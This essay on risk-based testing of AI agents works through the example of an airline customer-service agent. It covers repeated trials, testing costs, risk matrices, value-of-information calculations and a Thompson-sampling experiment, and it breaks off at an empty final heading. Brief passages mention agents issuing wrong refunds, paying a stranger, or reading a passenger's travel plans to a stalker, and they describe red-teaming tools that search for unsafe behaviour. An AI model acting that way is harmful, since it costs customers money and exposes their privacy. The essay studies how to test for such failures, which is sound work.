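# Risk-based testing of AI systems: which tests to run, how many, and how often

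## Why tests of AI systems have to be rationed

Risk-based testing is a way of deciding which parts of a system to test, and how thoroughly, by estimating how likely each part is to fail and how much harm a failure would do. Software testers developed it in the 1990s for programs too large to check completely. AI systems are even harder to test completely, because they accept almost any input, can answer the same input differently on two occasions, and are often changed by their developers after release.

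An airline might use an AI agent for customer service. An AI agent is a language model that can act through software tools as well as write replies, so this one could look up a booking, change it and issue a refund. *τ-bench* (2024) tested agents like this in simulated airline and retail customer service, and *AppSci-Bench* (2026) uses a task derived from the airline one to test whether AI can build such an agent. The airline has to decide whether its own agent is fit to handle customers' money, but it lacks the resources to test everything a customer might say.

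### What a test consists of

A *test case* is a specified input or task, together with a rule for judging the response. The airline might write one in which a customer demands a refund on a non-refundable fare, with the rule that no money may leave the airline's account. If the rule is wrong, the result can be misleading even when the input is good. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, because earlier researchers had found errors such as wrong answer keys in the other 24. An agent that does nothing passes 38% of the original airline tasks, according to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), presumably because the right outcome in many of them is to leave the database unchanged. In *AppSci-Bench*, an agent passes if the database ends in the required state and the customer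 has been told every required fact. A judge model also records whether the agent followed company policy, but that score does not count towards the result, so an agent could break policy and still get full marks.

A *scenario* is a test case that sets up an interactive task, with a database of bookings, a policy for the agent to follow, and a simulated customer who has a goal. A *trial* is one run of one scenario. A *failure mode* is a kind of input that the agent keeps handling badly, such as refunds on half-used return tickets.

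*Risk* combines the probability of a harmful failure with its severity, over a stated amount of use. Suppose the agent wrongly refunds $200 in one conversation per thousand. The expected loss is $10,000 a month at 50,000 conversations a month, but only $100 at 500. Rabanser and colleagues also base their safety score on the probability and severity of a violation. They leave this score out of their overall reliability average because averaging would hide rare but severe failures.

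*Coverage* is the share of a defined space of situations or failure modes that the tests have exercised. Suppose the airline sorts requests by six fare types, five kinds of change, four loyalty levels, eight bands of time before departure, three payment methods and ten reasons for asking. That makes 28,800 combinations. AppSci-Bench's airline set has 50 scenarios, which would cover at most 0.17% of them. If the airline had defined the space as only the five kinds of change, the same 50 scenarios could have covered all of it. Readers therefore need to know how the tester defined the space to interpret a coverage figure.

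Neither version of the space includes the conversation. If a customer has five plausible things to say at each of ten turns, each of the 28,800 combinations allows 5¹⁰ conversations, or nearly 9.8 million. Apollo Research (2024), which evaluates AI systems for dangerous behaviour, interviewed people in the field who shared the belief that existing evaluations could only spot-check the risks they addressed.

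A safety test is one trial of one hazard. For example, a simulated caller asks for a refund on a stranger's booking, and the agent either pays or does not. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The airline's safety case might cite the results of several thousand trials as evidence, along with a refund cap that the payment software enforces and a clerk who reviews every large payment. Without that argument, even a thousand passed tests don't show whether anyone tested the right hazards. El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, make a similar distinction between risk assessment, which identifies possible harms and decides what is acceptable, and evaluation, which measures whether and how often the failures happen.

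### Why one run is not enough

An ordinary program normally returns the same output when given the same input in the same state, so a tester can run the test once. A language model picks each piece of text by sampling from a probability distribution, so its output can vary between runs. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) lists errors in the agent's plug-ins as another source of variation. One early difference can change the course of a long task.

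An AI system's score can vary between runs of the same test, even with random sampling turned off. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports 60,000 attempts at software-repair tasks, with each of twelve configurations run ten times on the same 500 tasks. The gap between a configuration's best and worst runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Scores still varied at temperature zero, which should make a model always choose its most likely next word, because of rounding in the arithmetic and the way servers batch requests together.

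An average score also doesn't show how often an agent gets the same task right every time. One agent in that study, DeepSWE-preview, solved 34.4% of tasks on a single attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and only 15.5% on all five. A programmer can retry until something works, but an airline that has paid out a wrong refund has to recover the money, so it needs a figure closer to the rate for all five. If an agent passes a scenario in c of m trials, the usual estimate of the probability that k trials all succeed is C(c,k)/C(m,k), the number of ways to pick k trials from the successes divided by the number of ways to pick k from all m trials. For example, with 8 passes in 10 trials, the estimated chance of five passes in a row is 56/252, or 22%. The problem is smaller in stronger agents but still present. Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of tasks on one attempt and 49.1% on all five.

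Customer-service agents show the same pattern. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models five times on each task and scored consistency as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of trials that succeed. An agent that always passes or always fails scores 1. In their hypothetical example, an airline agent that approves a refund request on three of five identical attempts has p = 0.6 and scores 0.04. Consistency was low in every model, including the newest, released in May 2026. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation in the customer-service tasks. On the same expense-reimbursement task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), one model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another.

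Rare failures are even harder to see. For example, if an agent mishandles a scenario in 5% of trials, a single trial has a 95% chance of missing the fault. The chance of seeing it at least once in n independent trials is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, so it takes 59 trials to pass 95%. *τ-bench* ran each retail task at least 40 times to get reliable success rates.

### What evaluation costs

The *testing budget* is whatever limits the amount of testing: money, computing, staff time, or a permitted number of trials. The best public figures on money come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that runs agents through standard benchmarks. Hugging Face reports that the project spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks, or roughly $1.84 a run, with one attempt per task. Eight attempts per task would cost about $320,000. The project has since paused evaluations of new models to work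 on reliability.

One pass through the airline benchmark's 50 tasks cost between $0.31 and $180, depending on the agent, or about 0.6 cents to $3.60 per trial. Even at the lowest price, holding every conversation in the invented space above once would cost about $1.7 billion. A more sensible plan of running 50 scenarios 59 times each would cost about $18 with the cheapest agent and $10,620 with the most expensive. For an airline with a cheap agent, computing may not be what limits testing.

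Staff time may be short. People have to write the scenarios and read what went wrong. *AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for coding agents, describes grading long transcripts by hand as exhausting and error-prone. It uses language models for most of that work, but their judgments also need checking. Calendar time is short as well. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some testers reported getting far less time than before to study new models ahead of release.

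Evaluators have found ways to shrink some benchmarks. For tests made of fixed questions, Hugging Face cites 100- to 200-fold reductions in computing that barely changed the ranking of models. For agents, the best reductions are 2- to 3.5-fold, because every item is a long task with its own variation. Even that reduction may be of little use to the airline, because it comes from keeping only the tasks that past agents passed 30% to 70% of the time, which are the most useful for ranking agents. A scenario that agents pass 99% of the time would be dropped, even though the one failure in a hundred may send the refund to a stranger.

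### Where the idea came from

Reid (2024), in *Risk-Based Testing for AI*, dates risk-based testing to the early 1990s. Amland (1999), in *Risk Analysis Fundamentals and Metrics for software testing*, documents an early case, a retail banking system of about 730,000 lines of code that a software vendor built between June 1994 and October 1995. Construction ran late and left too little time for the original plan, which required every test to be written out beforehand. The vendor and its customer agreed to test every function to a minimum level and to spend the remaining effort where the probability of a fault times its cost was highest. The 20 transactions the customer considered most critical got extra testing, as did any other transaction found to have more than ten faults. The project used fewer hours than the vendor had estimated for the original plan, but that plan was never carried out,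 so the actual saving is unknown.

Bach (1999) published an article on heuristic risk-based testing in the same month as Amland's paper, and the approach later entered testing standards. *A Taxonomy to Assess and Tailor Risk-based Testing in Recent Testing Standards* (Großmann, Felderer and colleagues, 2019) shows that the 2013 edition of ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119-2, the international standard for test processes, included risk in four steps of test planning, from understanding the context to designing the test strategy. According to Reid, who convenes a working group on software testing standards, the 29119 series now makes risk the basis of all testing.

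Reid argues that AI changes the risks but not the method, which seems a little too strong. He says a passed test lowers the tester's estimate of the probability of failure, while a failed one raises it to 100% for those inputs and turns a risk into a known issue. This reasoning suits a program that gives the same result whenever it gets the same input. But an AI agent that fails one trial of a refund scenario may pass the next nine, so the tester has to estimate a failure rate. BSI's *ISO/IEC TR 29119-11*, an earlier guide to testing AI, recognised that AI systems can be non-deterministic and poorly specified, which makes it hard to say what counts as acceptable.

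The current document is ISO/IEC TS 42119-2:2025, a 34-page technical specification published by the International Organization for Standardization in November 2025 (ISO, 2025). It applies the 29119 series to AI and uses a system's risks to select suitable types of test. The final draft has clauses on identifying risks, types of test and measures of coverage, and an annex with an example risk assessment. None of the draft's headings refers to how many times to repeat a test or how long to wait before testing again. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models classed as posing systemic risk to evaluate them using standardised protocols, but El Filali and Bedar note that it offers little guidance on what the evaluation should contain.

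### Three choices, one budget

That leaves the airline to decide which tests to run, how many trials to give each, and how often to repeat them. All three choices draw on the same budget. At $3.60 a trial, $10,800 a year buys 3,000 trials. The plans below illustrate three ways to use them. The last column gives the chance that one round of testing reveals a fault that appears in 5% of trials of a scenario the plan covers.

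| Plan | Scenarios | Trials of each per round | Rounds a year | Chance of seeing the fault in one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 3,000 | 1 | 1 | 5% |
| Deep | 50 | 60 | 1 | 95% |
| Frequent | 50 | 5 | 12 | 23% |

The broad plan has the best chance of including a hazard that nobody thought important, but it will probably miss the hazard because it tries each scenario only once. The deep plan gives good estimates for 50 scenarios but no information about a model update that arrives the following month. The frequent plan, which tests monthly, would catch a large change soon after it happened. Each monthly round is weak evidence alone, though if the agent never changed, the twelve rounds would add up to the same 60 trials as the deep plan. Podivilov and colleagues chose something like the frequent plan. They used 16 scenarios, each with two simulated users of different temperament, and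 kept the set small so that they could run it often.

The airline can also adjust its plan as results come in. After five trials of every scenario, it could move trials from the scenarios that always pass to the ones that sometimes fail, much as the bank's testers did with their faulty transactions. This is *adaptive testing*, which means choosing the next test, or when to stop, based on the results so far. The airline would still need some idea of which scenarios to include in the first five trials.

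## Ranking tests by the risk they address

Before writing any scenarios, the airline can list the ways its agent might fail and rank them by how much harm each could do. The usual score is the probability of a failure multiplied by its impact. Reid adds frequency of use as a third factor.

### Estimating the score

Ranking tests by risk first requires a list of the risks. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (Zhou, 2026) sorts the failures of language-model features into six categories: factual errors and omissions, harmful or out-of-scope advice, breaches of privacy and security, bias, instability after updates, and adversarial misuse. Each category needs its own kind of test. For example, questions with known answers can reveal factual errors, while attack prompts can reveal openings for misuse.

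The table below scores three failures of the airline's agent. The figures are an illustration.

| Failure | Times the situation arises each month | Chance of failure each time | Cost per failure | Expected monthly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refunding a non-refundable fare | 2,000 | 1% | $200 | $4,000 |
| Quoting the wrong baggage fee | 10,000 | 3% | $10 | $3,000 |
| Paying a refund to a stranger | 50 | 2% | $1,500 | $1,500 |

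The second column is the *exposure*, or how often the situation arises. Without it, the stranger's refund would rank first, at $30 per occasion compared with $2 and $0.30. The airline can estimate exposure by counting past requests in its call-centre records, though the count may go out of date if customers start sharing a phrase that gets them a refund. The chance of failure comes from trials of the relevant scenarios. The cost includes the money lost and the staff time spent correcting the mistake.

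Exposure can also change how well a safeguard works. *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (Srivastava, 2026) describes a hypothetical refund system in which 1% of actions are unsafe and each one that gets through costs $200. At the pilot's 300 cases a day, the expected loss without any safeguard is $219,000 a year, which is within the $300,000 that the company will accept. At 1,644 cases a day, with the same error rate, it is $1.2 million. Reviewers can check 600 cases a day and catch 85% of the unsafe actions they see. They could check every case in the pilot, but at the higher volume they would stop only 31% of unsafe actions, leaving an expected loss of about $828,000 a year.

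The score also needs a range, because the chance of failure is an estimate. If the 1% in the first row came from 2 failures in 200 trials, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.1% to 3.6%, and the monthly loss could be from $500 to $14,000. With 20 failures in 2,000 trials, the range would narrow to about $2,400 to $6,200. Even then, the airline couldn't be sure that wrong refunds cost it more than wrong baggage fees. Srivastava's method allows for this uncertainty by rating a measured error rate on its 95% upper bound.

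### Risk matrices

Many companies don't have figures like these. Reid says businesses can rarely state the impact of a failure accurately, so testers usually rate likelihood and impact as low, medium or high and look up the risk in a grid called a *risk matrix*. Others rate each from 1 to 5 and multiply the two ratings. The ratings are *ordinal*, which means they give an order but don't show the size of the gaps between ratings.

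Multiplying ordinal ratings can put risks in the wrong order. Suppose each step up a scale means ten times the likelihood or ten times the cost. A $200 error in 1 of every 500 conversations has likelihood 3 (between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100) and impact 3 ($100 to $1,000), so it scores 3 × 3 = 9. A $50,000 error in 1 of every 20,000 conversations has likelihood 1 (below 1 in 10,000) and impact 5 (above $10,000), so it scores 1 × 5 = 5. But the first error costs an average of $0.40 per conversation and the second costs $2.50. Because the ratings behave like logarithms, adding them is closer to multiplying the actual likelihoods and costs. Adding gives 6 for both errors, which avoids reversing the order but still misses the sixfold difference in average cost.

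Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, analysed these grids mathematically and found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. One reason is that very different risks can share a cell. On the scale above, the cell for likelihood 3 and impact 3 covers risks from $0.10 to $10 per conversation.

Cox also found that matrices can be "worse than useless" when frequent failures tend to be mild and severe ones tend to be rare. Suppose a two-by-two matrix scores likelihood and severity from 0 to 1, counts anything above 0.5 as high, and rates a risk as low if both are low and medium if only one is high. Suppose also that each risk's likelihood and severity add up to 0.75. A risk with likelihood 0.6 and severity 0.15 rates as medium, and one with likelihood 0.35 and severity 0.4 rates as low, but multiplying likelihood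 by severity gives 0.09 for the first and 0.14 for the second. Every medium risk in this example has a smaller product than every low one, so tossing a coin would rank them better than the matrix does. AI agents may well have failures that follow this pattern, since developers tend to fix those that are both frequent and severe before release.

According to Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), many people believe that a risk matrix ranks risks in the same order as real figures would. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) argues for replacing ordinal ratings with numerical ranges and probability distributions. Julian Talbot (2018) defends matrices as a way to prompt discussion, keep a workshop on track and give priorities some consistency, while accepting that they can mislead. In a reply to critics, Talbot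 agrees with most of their findings but objects that judging a poorly defined matrix apart from its inputs doesn't show how matrices work in practice.

Reid argues in defence that real risks usually differ so much that informed guesses are good enough. That may be true of the extremes, but the two errors above differ sixfold and are still ranked in the wrong order. Reid and Cox largely agree, though, on how to use the scores. Reid says that a risk scoring 9 shouldn't get nine times the testing of a risk scoring 1, and Cox says that the categories can't be used to divide resources efficiently. The airline could use a matrix to start a discussion with its refund staff, then replace the ratings with estimates in dollars before dividing up its 3,000 trials. Srivastava uses a lookup table for ordinal ratings, which are never multiplied, and calculates expected loss separately.

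### From a list of risks to a list of tests

In *Tailorable Risk-Informed AI Test and Evaluation Strategy (TRAITES) Framework*, Lanus, Meno and Freeman (2025) of Virginia Tech propose a two-step method for choosing tests based on risk. Testers first list the risks that AI adds to a system, considering the stage of its life cycle, the problem it addresses, the type of learning algorithm, and its interactions with people, other software and its surroundings. They then choose test methods and measures to reduce those risks. The paper's main example is electronic warfare, where AI might identify radio signals or decide how to jam them.

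The framework also separates levels of testing. Ordinary software and hardware need ordinary tests, components that learn from data need their own, and the whole system needs tests that include its human operators. Another level covers when to test. For the airline, a payment cap with the wrong limit is an ordinary software fault, but a clerk who approves whatever the agent recommends is a fault in the whole system, and testing the agent alone would never reveal it. Lanus and colleagues recommend TRAITES but report no experiment comparing it with other ways of choosing tests.

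Lanus and colleagues describe testing as a way to "buy down" risk and ask when testers shouldn't use it, but they don't answer explicitly. Reid gives a partial answer. He would skip a test that costs more than the failure would, and many teams don't test risks that score below a set minimum. If a risk is high but the test needs expensive specialists or tools, he suggests that developers add a backup or that users do without the feature.

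Operators of refineries, chemical works and power stations face a similar choice about which equipment to inspect. In *risk-based inspection*, engineers use what they know about corrosion and other damage to estimate how likely each pipe or vessel is to fail. They also estimate how bad the failure would be, and give priority to equipment that scores high on both. Guidance on nuclear plants from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) likewise covers the potential for failure, its consequences and risk ranking.

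The comparison with AI is limited. Corrosion usually follows a known process, so last year's measurement of a pipe helps to predict its condition next year. An AI agent doesn't wear out, but a model update can change many of its behaviours overnight. Inspection planners also work out what an inspection is worth to the person deciding on repairs, and this method applies better to AI. *Fatigue inspection and maintenance optimization*, by Zou, Faber and colleagues, compares it with planning by reliability and by lifetime cost.

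### What a test result is worth

The *value of information* from a test is the expected loss avoided because its result can change a decision. Ranking tests by this value can give a very different order from ranking them by risk. Suppose a fault would cost the airline 1,000, a fix costs 50 and always works, and a perfect test is available. Let p be the chance that the fault exists. Without the test, the airline's expected loss is the smaller of 1,000p, from leaving the agent alone, and 50, from fixing it. With the test, the airline pays for the fix only when the fault exists, so its expected loss is 50p. The test is therefore worth min(1,000p, 50) − 50p before subtracting its price.

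| Chance of fault | Risk | Best choice without a test | Expected loss without a test | Expected loss with a test | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 900 | Fix | 50 | 45 | 5 |
| 10% | 100 | Fix | 50 | 5 | 45 |
| 1% | 10 | Leave alone | 10 | 0.5 | 9.5 |

If the probability of a fault is 90%, the airline should fix the agent even without a test, and testing has only a one-in-ten chance of saving the repair cost of 50. At 10%, the airline should still fix the agent if it can't test, but a test has a nine-in-ten chance of showing that the repair is unnecessary. If the test cost 10, only the 10% fault would be worth testing for. *Optimal Inspection of Network Systems via Value of Information Analysis* (Lin, Song and Pozzi, 2021) shows that in a choice like this, perfect information is worth most when the probability of failure equals the cost of repair divided by the cost of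 failure. In this example, that probability is 5%, and the test is worth 47.5.

A test reduces expected loss only if someone might act differently after seeing the result. A perfect test of the 10% fault has a one-in-ten chance of raising the estimate to 100% and a nine-in-ten chance of lowering it to zero, so the average estimate after the test is still 10%. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove more generally, in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, that information doesn't reduce the expected loss of a fixed action.

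Ranking by risk does work when the airline can't fix a fault without testing for it. Sending every refund to a clerk works whatever the cause of the errors, so it needs no test, but rewriting the agent's instructions may need transcripts that show what went wrong. If a rewrite that needed those transcripts were the only fix, the expected loss without a test would be the full risk, and the tests in the table would be worth 855, 95 and 9.5, in the same order as the risks. The airline should therefore work out what it could do without a test result before it ranks its tests.

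Real tests are imperfect, and a small one may be worth nothing. Suppose the fault, which has a 10% chance of existing, would appear in 5% of trials. Five trials without a failure would lower the chance that it exists only to 7.9%. The airline would leave the agent alone only if that chance were below 5%, so it would pay for the fix whatever the five trials showed. Getting below 5% would take 15 clean trials. Sixty trials would be worth about 41, close to the 45 for a perfect test. Srivastava therefore treats the value of perfect information as an upper limit and calculates the value of each proposed experiment separately.

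An evaluator who judged each trial on its own would never start this test, because no single trial could change the decision. Wang and colleagues met the same problem in a program that decides when an AI agent should check a stored fact before acting on it. The agent might send routine documents to an address it saved sixty days ago, for example, but confirm the address before sending something valuable. If no single check seems worthwhile, the program looks for a pair that is. On 640 test cases, each run three times, it spent 34% less on checks than a fixed policy with the same information, and neither the program nor the policy let a harmful action through. A simpler version cut the cost of checks by 21% in another environment, but the agent completed slightly fewer tasks. These results support the method for checks on single facts, but an airline testing a new agent would have much less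 data for estimating the probabilities the method needs.

Backup safeguards can also change which test is most useful. Suppose a $100,000 fraud succeeds only if the agent has a certain fault, which is 10% likely, and the payment cap is also broken, which is independently 1% likely. Repairing the whole system would cost $5,000. Finding the fault in the agent would raise the estimated chance of fraud from 0.1% to 1%, an expected loss of $1,000, which is less than the cost of the repair. Finding a broken cap would raise it to 10%, an expected loss of $10,000, which is enough to justify the repair. The airline should therefore inspect the cap, even though it is the more reliable of the two. Lin and colleagues prove that inspecting the most reliable part first is best for any system that fails only when all its parts fail, if the inspections are equally accurate and the decision concerns the system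 as a whole. If any one failure would make the system fail, the least reliable part should be inspected first.

### When the numbers are missing or wrong

The value of information from a test depends on the probability of failure, which may be unknown for a catastrophic failure. Testers who follow *Dealing with incomplete information*, guidance from the software-testing method TMAP, score an unknown chance of failure as medium, so only the possible damage affects the ranking. That would put a catastrophe near the top of the list for testing, which may be the wrong response.

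Suppose the agent has a tool that could cancel a whole day's bookings, which would cost the airline $50 million, and the airline could remove the tool for $20,000 a year. Removing it makes sense if the yearly chance of such a cancellation is above 1 in 2,500, or about 1 in 1.5 billion conversations at 600,000 conversations a year. If n trials produce no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, so the airline would need 4.5 billion clean trials to show that the rate was lower. Even at 0.6 cents each, the trials would cost $27 million, so the airline would do better to remove the tool without testing.

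Wang and colleagues prove a similar result for checks that sometimes give the wrong answer. As the possible loss grows, the best choice can change from acting without a check, to checking first, to declining without a check. The threshold for declining also depends on what declining costs. If removing the tool cost $5 million a year, the threshold would be a 10% yearly chance of disaster. About 17 million trials without a failure could rule that out for roughly $100,000, so testing might be worthwhile. But the trials would have to resemble real conversations, and they would provide little evidence about the risk from a customer who was deliberately trying to trigger the failure.

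Sometimes the airline knows the probability of a fault but counts only its own losses. If the agent reads out a passenger's travel plans to a stalker, the airline might pay 100 in compensation while the passenger suffers harm worth 1,000. With a 10% chance of the fault and a fix costing 50, a perfect test is worth 5 if the airline counts only its own losses, but 45 if it includes the passenger's. Without a test, the airline would leave the agent alone in the first case and pay for the fix in the second.

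*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) makes a related criticism of AI developers: without enforceable risk thresholds, people with an interest in deploying a system decide how much risk is acceptable, with no independent scrutiny. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) lists some partial remedies, including consulting affected communities and outside experts and giving the public a way to report problems and appeal decisions. But consultation won't assign a monetary value to every harm, so the airline could also set a maximum rate of privacy breaches that applies regardless of savings elsewhere. Under a similar rule in Srivastava's framework, a project that fails its expected-loss check can't make up for it with higher projected profits.

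Failures that nobody has listed are the hardest to rank. They have no score, so a ranking gives them no tests. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a report on AI in the US Air Force, calls it a certainty that deployed models will meet conditions missing from their training data and behave in unexpected ways. An incomplete score causes a similar problem. *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (2026), which describes a method that gives each scenario a fixed impact score before testing begins, acknowledges that a wrong score could leave important scenarios with too few trials. The lack of testing would not mean that those scenarios were safe.

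SERC's *2025 AI4SE SE4AI Final Report v2.1* (2026), the record of a US systems-engineering workshop, summarises two talks on ways to add to the list. Elena Charnetzki of the research organisation MITRE used hazard analysis to trace possible failures through the whole workflow, including the people who have to notice the AI's mistakes. Jon Vigil of OptTek Systems used optimisation algorithms to search for inputs that cause unsafe behaviour, and found weaknesses that ordinary tests had missed.

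The airline could also set aside 300 of its 3,000 trials for conversations drawn at random from customer records. That would give it a 95% chance of encountering any particular failure that occurs in 1% of conversations. Someone would have to read the transcripts to notice a failure nobody had anticipated, because there would be no rule to detect it.

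## Dividing a fixed number of trials as results come in

The airline can use a ranking of scenarios to choose where to begin. With adaptive testing, it has to decide after each result whether to keep running a scenario that has failed or try one that has passed so far, perhaps only by luck.

Statisticians call this a *multi-armed bandit* problem, after a gambler who faces a row of slot machines with different, unknown chances of paying out. The gambler has to divide a fixed number of coins between the machine that has paid best so far and others that might turn out to be better. In testing, each scenario is a machine, each trial is a coin, and a failure counts as a payout, because the tester is looking for failures. If I is a scenario's impact score, and F is 1 when a trial fails and 0 when it passes, the tester aims to maximize the total of I × F across all trials.

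### Thompson sampling

One of the oldest solutions is *Thompson sampling*, which William Thompson published in 1933. The tester keeps a probability distribution for each scenario's failure rate, usually a *beta distribution*. Beta(a, b) has a mean of a/(a + b) and gets narrower as a and b grow. *Analysis of Thompson Sampling for the multi-armed bandit problem* (2011) starts every slot machine (here, a scenario) at Beta(1, 1), which makes all rates between 0 and 1 equally likely. Each payout (here, a failure) adds 1 to a, and each pass adds 1 to b.

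To choose the next trial, a program draws one random failure rate from each scenario's distribution and multiplies it by the scenario's impact score. It runs the scenario with the largest product, updates that scenario's distribution, and draws again.

Suppose the airline has two scenarios, an untested refund with an impact score of 5 and a read-only fare lookup with an impact score of 1 that has failed all three of its trials. The refund is at Beta(1, 1), with a mean failure rate of 0.5, so its product averages 2.5. The lookup is at Beta(4, 1), with a mean of 0.8, so its product averages 0.8. The program would choose the refund 84% of the time. If the refund then passed eight trials in a row, it would be at Beta(1, 9), with a mean of 0.1 and an average product of 0.5, and the program would choose it only 22% of the time.

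A program that only compared the averages, with no random draws, would stop testing the refund after its fifth clean trial and not return to it while the lookup kept failing. Thompson sampling occasionally returns to it, in case the clean trials were luck, but runs few trials on options that have little chance of being the best. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017) gives an example with three machines, in which the method plays the most promising one 82% of the time and an uncertain one 18%, and almost never plays the third, which is very unlikely to be the best.

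### An experiment with an airline agent

Maji and Chowdhury tested this approach in *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, published in September 2026. They used 70 airline scenarios, 50 from τ-bench and 20 of their own, and recorded 824 trials of an agent built on GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model. Each scenario had between 6 and 17 trials. They then replayed the recordings to compare ways of dividing a fixed number of trials among the scenarios. Each time a method chose a scenario, it received the next result from a shuffled list of that scenario's trials. They repeated this with 30 different shuffles, using the same ones for every method.

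Impact scores followed a fixed rule. A scenario scored 5 if the correct solution included an irreversible action, 4 if it changed the database and involved a payment or a confirmation, 3 if it changed the database without either, and 1 if it only looked something up.

The experiment compared six methods:

- *Uniform* testing runs every scenario once, in a shuffled order, before running any of them again.
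- *Random* testing picks any scenario that has trials left.
- The *failure-rate* rule usually picks the scenario with the highest observed failure rate, but makes a random choice 10% of the time.
- The *risk-aware* rule does the same with impact multiplied by failure rate. Both rules treat an untested scenario as certain to fail, so that it gets a first trial.
- *Plain Thompson sampling* works as described above.
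- *Contextual Thompson sampling* also uses facts about each scenario that are available before any trial.

There are 17 of these facts, such as whether the customer wants to change a date or has to pay. After every trial, a logistic regression, a standard formula for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, predicts each scenario's failure rate from all the results so far. This prediction, p, counts as two imaginary trials, so an untested scenario starts at Beta(1 + 2p, 1 + 2(1 − p)). For example, if scenarios like the refund had failed 90% of the time, the refund would start at Beta(2.8, 1.2), with a mean of 0.7 instead of 0.5.

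The table shows the impact-weighted failures each method found as a share of what an *oracle* could find. The oracle is an imaginary tester who knows every recorded result in advance and picks the best ones.

| Method | 50 trials | 100 trials | 300 trials | 700 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 24.9% | 26.4% | 37.0% | 81.2% |
| Random | 23.9% | 26.3% | 36.5% | 82.4% |
| Failure-rate | 66.5% | 76.0% | 70.4% | 99.9% |
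| Risk-aware | 82.1% | 81.3% | 82.5% | 99.9% |
| Plain Thompson | 81.8% | 77.7% | 90.3% | 99.7% |
| Contextual Thompson | 86.1% | 79.7% | 90.1% | 99.7% |

With 50 trials, most of the improvement over uniform testing comes from reacting to results and multiplying by impact, which the simple risk-aware rule also does. The contextual method scored 215.4 out of a possible 250 and the risk-aware rule scored 205.3, a difference equal to about two failures with an impact of 5.

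Context added about 11 points at 50 trials and 10 at 100, but at larger budgets the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. With 50 trials and 70 scenarios, many scenarios have no results of their own, so their similarity to others is the only evidence available. With more trials, a scenario's own results outweigh the two imaginary trials. Removing the four facts that determine the impact score made no clear difference, so the benefit of context didn't come just from counting impact twice.

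Thompson sampling's exploration helped at larger budgets. The contextual method beat the risk-aware rule by 76 points at 300 trials and 46 at 500, and plain Thompson sampling did about as well as the contextual version at both budgets. Between 100 and 200 trials, no method was clearly best. Maji and Chowdhury point out that the risk-aware rule keeps making 10% of its choices at random, however much evidence it has. The rule probably also stops testing some scenarios too early. If a scenario passes its first trial, its observed failure rate is zero, so the rule retests it only through a random choice. Plain Thompson sampling would give the same scenario a Beta(1, 2) distribution, with a mean failure rate of one in three.

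The gain fades as the budget approaches the 824 recorded trials, because few failures are left to find. Of the 70 scenarios, 24 never failed. Uniform testing used 34% of its trials on these at every budget. The contextual method used 2.8% at 50 trials and 23% at 700, because by then it was running out of recordings of the scenarios that did fail. A live test has no such limit, so Thompson sampling could keep running the same broken scenario hundreds of times.

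### Finding the same failure again

That possibility points to a problem with the score, which gives full credit each time the same scenario fails. The oracle's 250 points at 50 trials come from 50 failures, each with an impact of 5. Since a scenario can have up to 17 recorded trials, as few as three scenarios could in principle account for all 50 failures.

Judging by the paper's cost figures, the contextual method found about 44 failures in 50 trials and uniform testing found about 22. But uniform testing doesn't repeat a scenario until it has run all 70, so its 22 failures came from 22 different scenarios. The paper doesn't report whether the contextual method's 44 failures came from at least that many. A developer who wanted a list of things to fix might have learned more from uniform testing, although many of the failures would have been minor. Their average impact was about 2.9, compared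 with 4.9 for the contextual method. Maji and Chowdhury acknowledge that finding more failures doesn't necessarily mean finding more kinds of failure.

Software testers face the same problem in *fuzzing*, which is running a program on huge numbers of altered inputs to find bugs. The tool that does this, a *fuzzer*, has to decide which input to alter next. According to *EcoFuzz*, a widely used fuzzer called AFL wastes much of its effort on inputs that follow paths the program already takes often. In *Make out like a (Multi-Armed) Bandit*, Luo, Herrera and colleagues (2023) used Thompson sampling to choose inputs, but counted a success only when an input produced new behaviour. Even then, the method kept selecting the same inputs, so they multiplied each random draw by a second one that favours rarely reached code. In tests, their scheduler outperformed 11 others on 26 of 35 programs.

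This correction is harder to apply to AI agents. A fuzzer records which parts of the program an input has reached, so it can recognise new behaviour automatically. When an agent issues two wrong refunds, there is no such record, so someone has to judge whether they have the same cause. *ProbeLLM* (2026) tries to make this judgement for language models by grouping similar failures into failure modes. It aims to find as many different recurring modes as the budget allows, so another example of a known mode adds little.

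*CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft Research system that searches for unsafe behaviour, uses Thompson sampling to choose among 12 categories of risk rather than individual scenarios. It tests every category once before favouring those where it finds failures. Each new test also has to differ from recent ones in some respect, such as the language, the user's role or the source of the instructions. This prevents near-copies, but the same fault could still appear in several languages and be counted each time. CART found more failures than a fixed set of prompts, but it also rewrote the prompts, so the comparison doesn't show how much the choice of category contributed.

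More simply, the airline could stop running a scenario after, say, its third failure, give the transcripts to a developer, and start again at Beta(1, 1) once the fault is fixed. Three failures would usually be enough to show that the first wasn't a fluke, and the old results wouldn't describe the repaired agent.

### How far the result applies

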